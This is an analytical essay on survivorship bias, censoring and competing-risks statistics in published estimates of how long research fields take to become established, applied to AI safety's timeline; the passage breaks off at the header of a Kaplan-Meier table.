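# Survivorship bias and the choice of comparison fields in historical estimates of how fast a research field can be built

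## The argument from past fields and its premises

Field-building is deliberate work to create or enlarge a research field. A research field is a group of researchers who share goals and basic knowledge and roughly agree on which problems are most important. Field-builders pay for professorships and fellowships, run conferences and training programmes, start journals, and persuade promising students to switch fields. The amount of such help that fields received as they grew has ranged from almost none to a great deal.

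AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in and around the field often ask whether it can mature before AI systems become powerful enough for mistakes to be catastrophic. A common answer is that earlier fields took decades to mature. The strength of this argument depends on which past fields are in the sample and which of them resemble AI safety.

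### When a field counts as established

Saying that a field took decades to build requires a definition of when it was built. Ben Snodin, who studied the histories of ten technology fields with Megan Kinniment, calls a field self-sustaining when it can attract the money and expertise it needs without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. "Established field" means the same thing. The core signs are an expectation of steady funding from diverse sources, many research groups that regularly apply for it, and a clear identity. Self-sustaining fields are often also large, respected by the mainstream and funded by several governments, but these are not core signs.

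Snodin and Kinniment judge that quantum computing was not yet an established field in 1993, just before Shor's algorithm was published. It then consisted of some theoretical work, apparently paid for by physics institutes and other funders of basic science. They count it as established from about 1996, when parts of the US government had begun to organise workshops and call for proposals, and experimenters had recently built the first quantum logic gate. Their other worked example is clean meat, which is grown from cells instead of cut from animals. In 2010 the Dutch government, for years a major funder, had recently withdrawn its money, and the field could still have faded away (Snodin calls this case fairly borderline). By 2013 Mark Post had presented a clean-meat hamburger at a televised tasting, startups existed, and a 2012 report had counted 30 laboratories at work.

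Both judgements are about money and people. Nobody had a useful quantum computer in 1996, and clean meat was not sold in shops in 2013. A field can be established and still be very far from its goal. This matters a good deal for AI safety, where the worry is whether the field will reach its goal.

AI safety is an awkward case under this definition because it has many recruits but few sources of funding. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The same article reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research and that non-profits depend on a small, close-knit group of donors. Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. Decisions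 by one or two funders could therefore put the field in trouble, even with so many applicants.

### Why the number of years matters

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists founding a research field, completing a PhD and training promising students as projects that bring large benefits, but only after a number of years. If AI transforms the world before then, much of the effort is wasted, so anyone choosing between a ten-year project and a two-year project needs some idea of how long fields take to build. Ord gives the encouraging example of AI governance. Ten years earlier, Allan Dafoe had told him about "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners whom many governments want to hire. That is fast growth, but we can't tell from a headcount whether the field would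 survive the loss of its main funders.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the team that funds such work at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reports that the team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025 and focuses mostly on AI. The post also describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding, and a quarter named a university group. The 60% figure is probably too high, because the team found some respondents through the organisations it funded and respondents knew who was asking. Even at face value, the survey is evidence that field-building moves people into a field, but it doesn't show whether field-building shortens the time a field takes to become established.

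Adding researchers might not bring success sooner if the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose that every promising approach to alignment needs thirty years of study, with each result building on the last. A hundred new researchers with a hundred new approaches would then make success more likely, but the earliest possible finish would still be thirty years after the first of them began. Real research is less rigid, and assistants and good support do speed a project up. Still, *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a forum post about the AI company's strategy, lists among its crucial questions whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research.

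### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument from past fields looks like this:

1. Past research fields took several decades to become established.
2. AI safety is like those fields.
3. Less time than that remains before AI systems become powerful enough for failures of safety to be catastrophic.

So AI safety will not mature in time.

No canonical text sets out the argument in this form. The public versions are informal, and the most direct ones appear in forum comments, which typically say that a demanding new field takes something like 30 to 40 years to mature but don't list the fields behind that figure. The estimate of the time remaining is sensitive to the start date chosen. If AI safety is 10 to 15 years old, it has 15 to 30 years left. Alignment grew from the work of the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and counting from the institute's founding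 instead makes the field about 25 years old, with 5 to 15 years left.

More careful writers have published similar arguments. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence draws on climate science. Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and something like a scientific consensus probably formed about eighty years later. The post attributes the delay to science's conservative rules about which evidence counts, and warns that AI is changing much faster than a solid picture can form under those rules. One of its examples comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A randomised trial there had found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When the researchers tried to test tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or switched tasks for fear of having to do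 their normal work without AI.

Yet the post does not draw the pessimistic conclusion. Rapid progress also produces evidence rapidly, so a consensus on AI risk might form as fast as AI advances rather than as slowly as consensus formed in climate science. Climate science is also a single case, chosen because it is famous and slow.

Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, gives a version of the argument without a timescale. He holds that no mature science of artificial minds exists and that the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without one. He does not think more years would be enough, because he thinks research that helps people aim an AI system also helps them make it more capable, and that the gains in capability probably come first.

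Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares take this further on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* they say alignment is in its infancy, roughly where alchemy stood in relation to chemistry. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) they guess that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but that three hundred years without retries would very likely leave researchers agreeing on a wrong theory. If they are right, the chance to retry matters more than the number of years.

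Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is at the other end of the range of views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend the time on alignment. He is hardly neutral, since his company builds the models, but his reason deserves attention. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of it, so a year of work would be more useful now.

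These writers are timing different events. Snodin and Kinniment date when a field can support itself, the climate example uses the date of a consensus, and Soares is waiting for a theory that predicts how artificial minds behave. A field usually needs to be able to pay its researchers well before it settles its main questions, so evidence about when fields become self-supporting is not enough to date the other two events. The argument in premises also changes which event it is about, from "established" in its first line to "mature" in its conclusion.

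### Which fields are in the sample

Premise 1 is a claim about past fields in general, but nobody has a complete list of them, so people work from the fields they can think of.

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only cases that passed some selection. A standard example is a mutual fund company that reports the average past return of the funds it sells today. This leaves out the funds it closed or merged away, often for poor performance, so the average is too high. Research fields are selected by what people remember and record. A successful field has departments, textbooks and retired founders who give interviews. When a dozen people try to start a field and then drop it, they leave behind a few conference papers, and nobody has a reason to write the field's history.

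Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some headway without becoming established, and hard to find data on them. Eight of their ten fields did become established, but because of this difficulty, that proportion is very weak evidence about a new field's chances.

Survivorship bias clearly inflates the average returns of mutual funds. Its effect on the average age at which fields become established is less obvious, because a field that died has no such age to include. Fields that are still active but not yet established after forty years bias the estimate in a different way.

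### Which fields resemble AI safety

Premise 2 requires judging which past cases the new case resembles. Suppose a family wants to know when its new kitchen will be ready. The builder's last five kitchens took six weeks each, but kitchens in houses as old as theirs usually take five months because of problems found behind the walls. Each set of past cases is a reference class, a set used to forecast a new case. Both sets are relevant, so the family has to decide which one its kitchen resembles more closely.

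AI safety fits several classes of field about equally well. It is partly an attempt to develop a technology, like the fields in Snodin and Kinniment's study, and partly a science of risk whose findings governments would have to accept, like climatology. It also resembles branches of engineering that grew safer by learning from accidents. Early submarines, for example, often flooded, crashed or exploded, and the survivors learned from it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that alignment can mature this way. If they are right, the prospects for AI safety are worse than the comparison with engineering suggests.

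Other differences could help AI safety develop faster than past fields did. Experiments on AI models take much less time than experiments in biology, and as Transformer describes, AI safety researchers post results online without waiting for peer review, although their work then gets less outside scrutiny. AI systems might also do part of the research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme is worth starting, because capable AI researchers could later take it up. No past field had this prospect, so nobody can estimate its effect from the historical record.

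Premise 3 rests on forecasts of AI progress, and experts disagree widely about these. Whether it holds also depends partly on what people choose to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but calls for legislation that would slow development enough to proceed safely. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 can treat them as a reason to seek more time, not only as a reason to despair.

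Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. "Several decades" describes a typical field, and some fields mature faster. It would follow only that AI safety will *probably* not mature in time, and how probable this is depends on the whole spread of past durations.

### Three questions about speed

"How long does it take to build a field?" can mean at least three things:

- How long did the successful fields take?
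- How likely is a new field to be established by a given age, say 20 years?
- How long would a field take if it could not die?

Suppose, for example, that the median time to the degree among people who hold a doctorate is six years. A student who starts today has a less than even chance of earning one in that time, because many who start will leave without it. The median time if nobody could drop out would also differ from six years, because those who leave may well include many who were progressing slowly. These are three different measures of how long a doctorate takes, and they can be far apart even when all are correct.

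The same is true of research fields, where people with different decisions to make need different answers. A donor deciding whether to fund a brand-new field should ask how likely it is to become established by a given age, counting the fields that died. For AI safety, if its present funders are sure to stay, the time a field would take if it could not die is more relevant, although no one can observe that time directly. A list of famous fields and their durations, the usual evidence for premise 1, shows only how long the successful fields took.

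## How the best-known timescale figures were obtained

Two published medians could be used for premise 1. The median is about 45 years in a study of large social-change campaigns and 18 years in Snodin and Kinniment's study of ten technology fields. Two further sets of case histories include many dates but no timescale estimate.

Any such median depends on which cases the researchers included and which events they chose as the start and end of the period measured. The two medians differ in all three choices, so they estimate different quantities.

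### The 45-year figure

The longer figure dates from 2017, when Ditkoff and Grindle examined 15 initiatives of the past century in *Audacious Philanthropy*, an article for the *Harvard Business Review*. Both worked at the Bridgespan Group, a non-profit that advises philanthropists. They were writing for wealthy donors who hoped to end problems such as homelessness but were frustrated by the results of years of large gifts. They looked for efforts that had succeeded in order to learn what works.

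Three of the 15 are political movements: the campaign against apartheid in South Africa, the campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States, and the Fair Food Program, through which tomato pickers in Florida won better pay. Eight spread a health or safety measure: polio vaccination, tobacco control, hospice care, CPR training, child car seats, motorcycle helmets in Vietnam, a rehydration mixture for children in Bangladesh, and cheap cataract surgery at the Aravind hospitals in India. The other four are free school lunches, the 911 emergency number, public libraries and the television programme *Sesame Street*.

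None of these cases is a research field, although several relied on research. The American Cancer Society and others funded decades of studies on the harm tobacco does, and researchers had to simplify CPR before ordinary people could remember it. But each case aimed to change how large numbers of people live, so a group of scientists with steady funding and a shared set of problems would not have counted as a success.

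Ditkoff and Grindle report that nearly 90% of the efforts (probably 13 of the 15) took more than 20 years and that the median was about 45 years. They also report that 80% needed a change in government funding, policy or action, that nearly three quarters involved active coordination across sectors, and that at least two thirds had a donor who gave $10 million or more at once.

These facts all come from campaigns that won. Perhaps most campaigns that lost also sought government help and went on for decades. Nobody can tell from this sample, because it was limited to successful campaigns.

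Ditkoff, Grindle and colleagues (2017) acknowledge part of this, writing that luck and timing matter and that causality is impossible to prove. On a companion web page, *15 Success Stories of Audacious Philanthropy for Large-Scale Social Impact*, they concede that their data set is too small to establish a causal connection for the five practices they recommend to donors, such as setting "winnable milestones". A larger set of successes wouldn't solve the selection problem, though, because it would still contain no failures.

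The years in which each effort began and ended are harder to determine. Ditkoff and Grindle do not list them beside the median, and the companion page has no such list either. The dates in their short histories show how much the choice of starting year matters. The campaign for same-sex marriage ended with a Supreme Court ruling in 2015. It took a little over ten years if counted from the early 2000s, when major donors took up that specific goal, but activists had worked for gay rights in general for decades before that.

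The tomato pickers are a similar case. Their community decided it had had enough in 1996, after a crew leader beat a worker for asking for a water break, and growers agreed to better pay and conditions 14 years later, in 2010. Workers had put up with wage theft and abuse for decades before 1996, so counting from the start of the problem gives a much longer time than counting from the start of the organised response. For apartheid, the cited interval runs from the first apartheid laws to the end of the system, more than four decades later. This is how long the problem lasted, and the campaign against it cannot have lasted longer.

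The end date of each effort is also unclear. The authors say that none of the 15 achieved total victory: children still die in car accidents, some schoolchildren still go hungry, and farmworkers still don't earn enough to live on. Polio vaccine became available in 1955 and the disease is "virtually" eradicated, so by a strict standard the polio effort is still unfinished. The authors evidently stopped counting once the benefit was large and visible, and different people would place that point in different years.

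They add one example from outside their sample, taken from the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande. Doctors took 30 years to accept hand washing and the sterilising of instruments after a leading medical journal published conclusive evidence for both. The 30 years are counted from when the main research was finished.

### The 18-year figure

Snodin and Kinniment wanted to know how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, and the durations were almost a by-product. For each field they recorded whether each of 29 conditions held in a given year, in most cases for every year from 1920 to 2020. One condition was that an early prototype existed, and another was that at least five or so interested researchers were in fairly regular contact. Fields that met about 13 or fewer conditions were very unlikely to be self-sustaining, and fields that met 19 or more were very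 likely to be.

Their ten fields were:

- artificial intelligence
- fusion power
- quantum computing
- solid-state batteries
- RNA vaccines
- clean meat
- DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA
- genetic circuits, in which engineers make genes switch one another on and off somewhat like electronic components
- atomically precise manufacturing, the proposal to assemble products atom by atom
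- Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme that aims to repair the damage of ageing

The two researchers wanted fields that resembled the emerging technologies people might care about today. They preferred fields with a clear technological goal and end point, in which academics did a good part of the work. They tended to choose recent fields and large ones, partly because large fields leave more records. They acknowledge that the list partly reflects what they already knew about, what they could find online and what people in their networks suggested.

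They set written rules for when the period they measured starts and ends. It starts in the origin year, when someone first deliberately explored the technology; having the idea is not enough. For DNA nanotechnology they chose 1982, when Ned Seeman published a paper on the possibility of building lattices from DNA. The period ends in the first year in which the field is self-sustaining.

Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. Genetic circuits was the quickest and clean meat the slowest. The median is 18 years, halfway between 17 and 19. Atomically precise manufacturing and the anti-ageing programme had not become self-sustaining when Snodin wrote. One was then 31 years old and the other 40.

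The 18-year figure excludes these two fields because they have no finishing date, but Snodin separately ran a survival calculation that includes them.

The median is fairly stable within the list of eight, since removing any single field changes it to 17 or 19 years. The mean is much less stable, falling from 23.5 years to just under 18 when clean meat, whose start date is open to dispute, is removed. The median's stability suggests that an error in a single field would matter little, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had picked ten other fields.

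Snodin and Kinniment dated the fields quickly by a historian's standards. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours collecting the data for a field, and five or six hours for the two fields they already knew well. They worked mostly from Wikipedia and web searches, which often led them to skim papers or books, and they used only sources in English. Snodin says that for many fields a range of years could reasonably have counted as the year of establishment.

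For quantum computing, the researchers chose 1996, but 1994, the year of Shor's algorithm, would also have been defensible. A two-year difference like this hardly matters to a median of 18 years.

For each field, the same person judged both the 29 conditions and the year of establishment, which may have biased them towards a year in which several conditions were first met together. Snodin checked for this by testing how well the count of conditions in one year predicted establishment in the same year, in later years and in earlier ones. The fit was sharply better when both came from the same year. That could reflect real turning points, such as the televised tasting of a clean-meat burger in 2013, or bias in the dating. He found the sharp improvement "a bit suspicious" and avoided results that depended on the exact year.

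The two researchers had first hoped to avoid personal judgement by using a rule to set the year a field was established. They considered basing the rule on counts of papers, patents or mentions in books, or on funding data. Funding data were very hard to get. Paper counts were easier to get, but searches returned many unrelated papers and probably missed relevant ones, especially from the early years, before a field had settled on its vocabulary. They found no rule based on paper counts that satisfied them.

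The 18-year figure covers only the time until a field first becomes self-sustaining, and the researchers didn't worry much about whether it stayed so. Snodin says that AI itself arguably stopped being self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000. The definition also sets no condition on funders' motives. One reader objected in the comments that a field could qualify by drawing huge sums from companies that hoped to bias its results to avoid regulation.

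Snodin advises readers to begin with what is true "for these 10 technology fields" and to think carefully before applying it to technology fields in general. He warns that the median is probably very sensitive to the choice of fields, and that he and Kinniment may have picked big fields that take especially long. He thinks the choice of the two unestablished fields probably reflects his and Kinniment's contact with effective altruists, rationalists and futurists, so those fields may be unusually ambitious and unusually likely to meet resistance from mainstream scientists.

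### Case histories without a timescale

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) while working at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, to learn how philanthropists had helped young fields grow. He explains that he chose cases mostly because they seemed similar to research on the risks of advanced AI, as he and his colleagues saw that field in mid-2016, and because good sources on their history seemed to be available.

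He wrote up eight cases: bioethics, cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them), molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the American conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, American environmentalism and animal advocacy. Only about half of these are research fields in the ordinary sense. The others, like Ditkoff and Grindle's campaigns, are movements to change laws, policies or habits.

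He investigated bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other seven cases more quickly, and he warns that his impressions of those seven are more likely to be wrong. For the conservative legal movement, he relied mainly on a book by Steven Teles, which he admired, and he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the subject. In total, he read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories.

His main conclusion is that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often work. They include conferences, fellowships and professorships for academic fields, and student clubs, local meetings and popular media for movements. He also found that fields differ greatly in who pays for them, how actively the funders steer, and how much of the growth comes from deliberate work rather than outside events.

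"Often" is hard to interpret here. One of his starting points was a spreadsheet of cases linked from an earlier post, "Philanthropy's Success Stories", and a preference for cases with good sources favours fields that somebody thought worth a history. He did include two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which makes his sample less one-sided than the 15 campaigns. Still, nobody could use it to estimate how often a conference or a fellowship programme fails to help a field grow.

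Muehlhauser gives no general timescale, and he may have been right not to, because any figure taken from his dates depends on the field and starting point chosen. Neoliberalism began with a gathering of 26 thinkers in 1938 and had become the dominant economic outlook in the United States and Britain by 1980, 42 years later. In bioethics, a 1972 survey of American medical schools found that none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. That is 12 years from the survey, but scholars had been holding conferences on the subject since the early 1960s.

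Environmentalism seems to have grown even faster, although the conservation movement was already old by 1965. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution among the national problems most in need of government attention rose from 17% to 53%, according to Gallup.

The John A. Hartford Foundation's work in geriatrics doesn't show how long it takes to create a field, because geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the foundation decided to build it up in the early 1980s. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants in the area. Enlarging an existing specialty over those three decades was also field-building, but of a different kind from creating a new one.

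The fourth study, *Establishing a research field in natural sciences* (2020), comes from Animal Ethics, a charity that hopes to see new fields created to benefit animals, especially wild ones. A team listed ten candidate fields, from population ecology to experimental philosophy. They looked for fields established in recent decades, because conditions then were more like conditions now. They also wanted fields in or near the life sciences that combined facts with values, as a science of animal suffering would have to.

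Only animal welfare science and conservation biology clearly met all these conditions. The team added cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, mainly because it concerns animals. They reviewed the literature on each field and contacted sixteen experts, eight of whom agreed to take part.

The Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, an early forerunner of animal welfare science, began in 1926, but little followed for decades. In 1964 Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, an exposé of factory farming in Britain. Public anger led the government to appoint a committee, which reported in 1965, and public money for research followed. An important journal started in 1974. According to Animal Ethics, scientists widely recognised the field as legitimate by the late 1980s and early 1990s. That was about 25 years after Harrison's book and more than 60 after the federation's founding.

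For conservation biology the starting points are even further apart. Aldo Leopold helped set up one of the first university departments of wildlife ecology in the 1930s, and academics founded the journal *Biological Conservation* in 1968. Many historians date the discipline proper from a conference in San Diego in 1978. A second conference, in 1985, ended with a decision to create a professional society and a new journal. If that decision marks the field's establishment, the field took about 50, 17 or 7 years to build, depending on the starting point. The number of university and college programmes grew from 16 in 1990 to 108 in 2006, so a stricter definition of "established" could add another decade or two.

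Cognitive ethology began with Donald Griffin's 1976 book *The Question of Animal Awareness*. A symposium followed in 1987, and a series of books came out in the 1990s and early 2000s. When the charity reported in 2020, 44 years after Griffin's book, the field was still small and less formally established than the other two.

Griffin's approach spread into the cognitive sciences, and far more scientists now accept that animals have minds worth studying, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. But few of those scientists call themselves cognitive ethologists. A field can apparently get much of its argument accepted without becoming large, and a study that times only the growth of institutions would miss that.

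The charity's team did not try to average these histories. They found it difficult to draw general lessons because so much depended on circumstances outside universities, and they admit that most of the actions they recommend are common sense. In a post introducing the study, Animal Ethics said more bluntly that it is very hard to apply lessons from certain fields to others. An average would not have meant much anyway, because there were only three fields and the team chose two of them partly because they were already established.

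### What 18 and 45 years measure

Distinguishing failed fields from non-starters helps when comparing the samples. A failed field is one that people tried to build but that died before it was established. A non-starter is a proposed field that stays alive for years without becoming established.

| Study | Sample | Failures included | Clock | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditkoff and Grindle | 15 social-change campaigns, all successful | None | From the start of an effort to large-scale benefit, with no rule given beside the figure | Median about 45 years; nearly 90% over 20 years |
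| Snodin and Kinniment | 10 technology fields | 2 of 10, both non-starters | From first deliberate work to self-sustaining | Median 18 years, for the 8 established fields |
| Muehlhauser | 8 fields and movements | 2 of 8, both non-starters | None | None |
| Animal Ethics | 3 fields in the life sciences | None that died; 1 of 3 less established | None | None |

None of these cases is a field that died, and the samples aren't fully independent. Muehlhauser's molecular nanotechnology is essentially the same field as Snodin and Kinniment's atomically precise manufacturing, so one well-documented disappointment appears in two of the four studies.

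The two medians measure the time to different endpoints, so they are not a range for how long a field takes to build. The 18-year median runs until a group of researchers no longer depends on a few backers, and the 45-year median runs until large numbers of people are better off. The same piece of work can reach the first endpoint long before the second, and both figures could be accurate for it.

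RNA vaccines show the gap between building a field and delivering a product. Research on RNA as a medicine took off in the early 1990s after a strong initial result, then stalled when the treatment proved deadly in animals. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way around a key safety problem, and Snodin cites their paper as a possible turning point for the field. The general public first received RNA vaccines 15 years later, at the end of 2020. The gap is wider in fusion power. Researchers in several countries formed an open field after governments declassified the work in the 1950s, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

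## What missing fields do to the estimate

Survivorship bias affects the argument from past fields, since none of the four studies includes a dead field and the 18-year median leaves out the two unfinished fields. A small model and the ten-field data both suggest that including the missing fields would raise the figure, which would make AI safety's chances worse than the histories imply.

### Fields that died

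Suppose that a new field's uncertain early life ends when the field either becomes established, at a yearly rate *a*, or dies, at a yearly rate *d*. If *a* is 0.02, about 2% of the fields that are still uncertain become established each year. Death is called a competing risk because it prevents the event being timed, which here is becoming established.

Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, explain such processes by describing how to simulate them. For each case, draw the time of the first event from the sum of the two rates. Then draw the kind of event in proportion to the rates, which gives establishment a probability of a/(a + d). If both rates stay constant throughout a field's life, four results follow:

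- The share of fields that ever become established is a/(a + d).
- Those fields take 1/(a + d) years on average.
- A field that could not die would take 1/a years on average.
- The share of all fields started that are established by age T is [a/(a + d)] × (1 − e^(−(a + d)T)).

The last quantity is the cumulative incidence, which keeps dead fields in the count. Its factor e^(−(a + d)T) is the chance that a field has neither died nor become established by age T. The averages follow because an event with a constant yearly rate r takes 1/r years on average, much as rolling a six with a fair die takes six rolls on average. The average for the successes contains d as well as a because the simulation first draws the age at which an event happens, then whether the field becomes established or dies. Successes therefore become established at the same average age as failures die.

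If a = 0.02 and d = 0.08, and 1,000 fields start together, then after ten years about 126 are established, 506 are dead and 368 are still trying. Eventually 200 become established and 800 die. The 200 successes take 10 years on average, but if fields could not die, the average would be 50 years.

A historian who knows only the 200 successes will find that 63% of them were established within ten years. Among all the fields that people started, only 12.6% were. Both figures are correct, but 12.6% is the relevant one for a donor considering a brand-new field.

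The successes are quick because most of the slow fields die before they can succeed. At this death rate, a field that needs 5 years has a 67% chance of surviving that long, and a field that needs 40 years has a 4% chance. The successes are therefore quicker on average when the death rate is higher, as the following figures show. They all use a = 0.02 and differ only in the death rate.

| Yearly death rate | Share ever established | Average time of the successes | All fields: established by year 10 | All fields: established by year 30 |
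|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 years | 18.1% | 45.1% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 25 years | 16.5% | 34.9% |
| 0.08 | 20% | 10 years | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| 0.18 | 10% | 5 years | 8.6% | 10.0% |

A new field is least likely to be established by any given age under the conditions in the bottom row, although someone who read only the column of averages would think those conditions were the best.

This also means we can't work out a from the successes alone, because their average time depends only on a + d. The average would be ten years whether every field succeeds (a = 0.1 and d = 0) or only one in a hundred does (a = 0.001 and d = 0.099). In the second case, a field that could not die would take a thousand years on average to succeed.

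The same arithmetic can make helpful support look harmful. Suppose a donor's grants cut a field's death rate from 0.08 to 0.02. Researchers then feel less pressure to find other funders, so the rate of becoming established also falls, from 0.02 to 0.015. Successful fields now take an average of 29 years to become established instead of 10, and someone who studied only those fields would conclude that the donor had greatly slowed them down. But the share of all fields established by year 10 is practically unchanged at 12.7%, and the share established by year 30 rises from 19% to 28%. Allignol and colleagues describe the same pattern in medical trials, where a treatment that lowers the rates of two competing events can still increase the number of patients who eventually experience one of them.

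### How far this depends on constant and independent rates

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the assumption that rates are constant. Suppose instead that fields die at a rate of 0.4 per year for their first four years and not at all after that. With a still at 0.02, 23% of fields become established, close to the 20% in the main example, but the successes take 45 years on average instead of 10. Early deaths remove fast and slow fields almost equally, because few fields of either kind would have become established within four years.

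Leaving out failed fields can bias the estimate only if fields differ in how long they take to establish. If establishment always took 25 years, the successful fields would average 25 years no matter how many others failed.

Real fields probably go through an early period when they are unlikely to become established. Five of Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields were established by year 19. If the chance of establishment were the same every year, about 42% would have been established by year 15, but only one of the ten was. Snodin also found that prototypes, networks of researchers and funding that tolerates failure mostly appeared during the 20 years before establishment, so a very young field presumably has little chance of becoming established.

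The gap is smaller, though still large, if the model includes an initial period in which no field can become established. If that period lasts ten years and the rate of establishment is 0.025 a year afterward, fields that cannot die take an average of 50 years to become established. With a death rate of 0.08 a year throughout, only 11% of fields succeed, and those take an average of 19.5 years.

The direction of the effect follows from a much weaker assumption, that a field's risk of dying is unrelated to how long it would need to succeed. Each extra year a field needs is another year in which it could die, so the fields that succeed cannot take longer on average than all fields would if none died.

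Statisticians call that condition independent risks, and the 50-year figure depends on it completely. Suppose 20% of new fields are sound and 80% are hopeless. Sound fields never die, and they become established at a rate of 0.1 a year. Hopeless fields never become established, and they die at a rate of 0.1 a year. The historical record would match that of the main example exactly: 20% of fields succeed, the successful ones take 10 years on average, and 12.6% of all fields are established by year 10. But keeping every field alive would not lead any more of them to become established, so the average time for all fields would not be finite.

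The same record also fits a much more favorable scenario, in which every field that dies is one year away from becoming established. Without deaths, all fields in this scenario would become established, after 10.8 years on average.

A perfect list of which fields succeeded, which died and when would not distinguish these worlds. Allignol and colleagues note that such data generally cannot show how the two risks depend on each other, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption of independence "untestable". This problem does not affect the share of fields that succeed, the time the successes took or the cumulative incidence, because they can be computed from observable events.

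This is a problem for AI safety. If the present funders stay, the figure that matters most is how long a field would take to build if it could not die, and that is the one figure even a complete history could not provide.

### Fields that have not finished

A field can also be missing from a list because it is slow. A list of fields that are established today leaves out every field that is still being built. Statisticians call this right truncation, which means that the sample includes only cases in which the event has already happened.

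Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain the problem with early records of COVID-19 in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. Suppose researchers want to know the average time from first symptoms to death in fatal cases, but have records only of people who had died by 5 April 2020. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March is in the records only if they died within 16 days, and one whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within 5 days. The average in the records is therefore too short, even if every date is accurate.

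If a is again 0.02 for research fields, but no field ever dies and all of them started 30 years ago, then 45% are established by today. These took 13.5 years on average, although the true mean is 50 years. In general, if the fields started W years ago, the average time among those established so far is 1/a − W/(e^(aW) − 1).

That average mostly reflects the length of the window. If the true mean were 100 years, the fields established so far would average 14.3 years, and if it were 1,000 years, they would average 14.9. As the true mean rises, the average approaches 15 years, half the window. A short average among recent successes is therefore almost no evidence that fields can be built quickly.

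Fields do not all start in the same year. If people had started them at a steady pace over the 30 years, many would still be young, and the established ones would average only 9 years. A growing number of new fields would lower the average further. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same effect in the pandemic, where the bias towards short stays is worse while infections are rising because a larger share of the patients fell ill recently.

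When the sample leaves out fields that died, the 10-year figure is still correct for the fields that succeeded. Right truncation is worse in this respect because it leaves out slow fields that have yet to become established. The 13.5-year figure is therefore correct only for the successes so far, and it will rise as those slower fields become established.

A sample of successes also cannot show how many fields take longer than the window, as Seaman and colleagues prove for the general case. The same list of established fields, with its 13.5-year average, is consistent with every field being established within 30 years, or 45% of them, or one in a thousand. Fitting a smooth curve to the list does not help, because a curve that fits perfectly inside the window may be quite wrong outside it. Seaman and colleagues warn that some very ill COVID-19 patients might survive on ventilators for a long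 time, forming a second group that early records would not contain. Non-starters could be such a group among research fields, if a few devoted people keep them going for decades.

The effects of the two omissions do not simply add up, because a high death rate leaves few slow fields still undecided when the window ends. With the death rate back at 0.08 and the same 30-year window, the successes so far average 8.4 years, compared with 10 in the long run. The difference is small because only 5% of fields are still undecided after 30 years.

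Snodin and Kinniment's 18-year median has some of this bias, because they preferred recent fields. DNA nanotechnology, for example, began in 1982, so it could count as a success by 2020 only if it took 38 years or less. But they also kept unfinished fields in the data, so the bias can be partly corrected.

### Putting the unfinished fields back

The two unfinished fields are censored cases, meaning that they had not become established when the data ended. Their times are known only to be at least 31 and 40 years. Dropping these fields shortens the estimate, and so does treating them as finished when the data ended.

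In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 people to test how dropping censored cases, those whose data end before the event, affects the estimate. About a third of the people were censored. The true median time was 25 years. Dropping the censored people gave a median of 22.1 years, while the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard method for such data, gave 25.1.

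The estimator counts each field for as long as it is known to have been observed without becoming established. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) sets out the steps, which are easy to follow by hand for ten fields. The share of fields not yet established starts at 1, since no field is established at age 0. At each age when a field becomes established, the estimator takes the fields that were unestablished and under observation just before, and multiplies the share by the fraction of them that remain unestablished. When a field's record ends without success, the estimator drops it from later counts but leaves the share unchanged.

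| Age in years | Fields under observation just before | What happens | Fraction still unestablished | Share not yet established |
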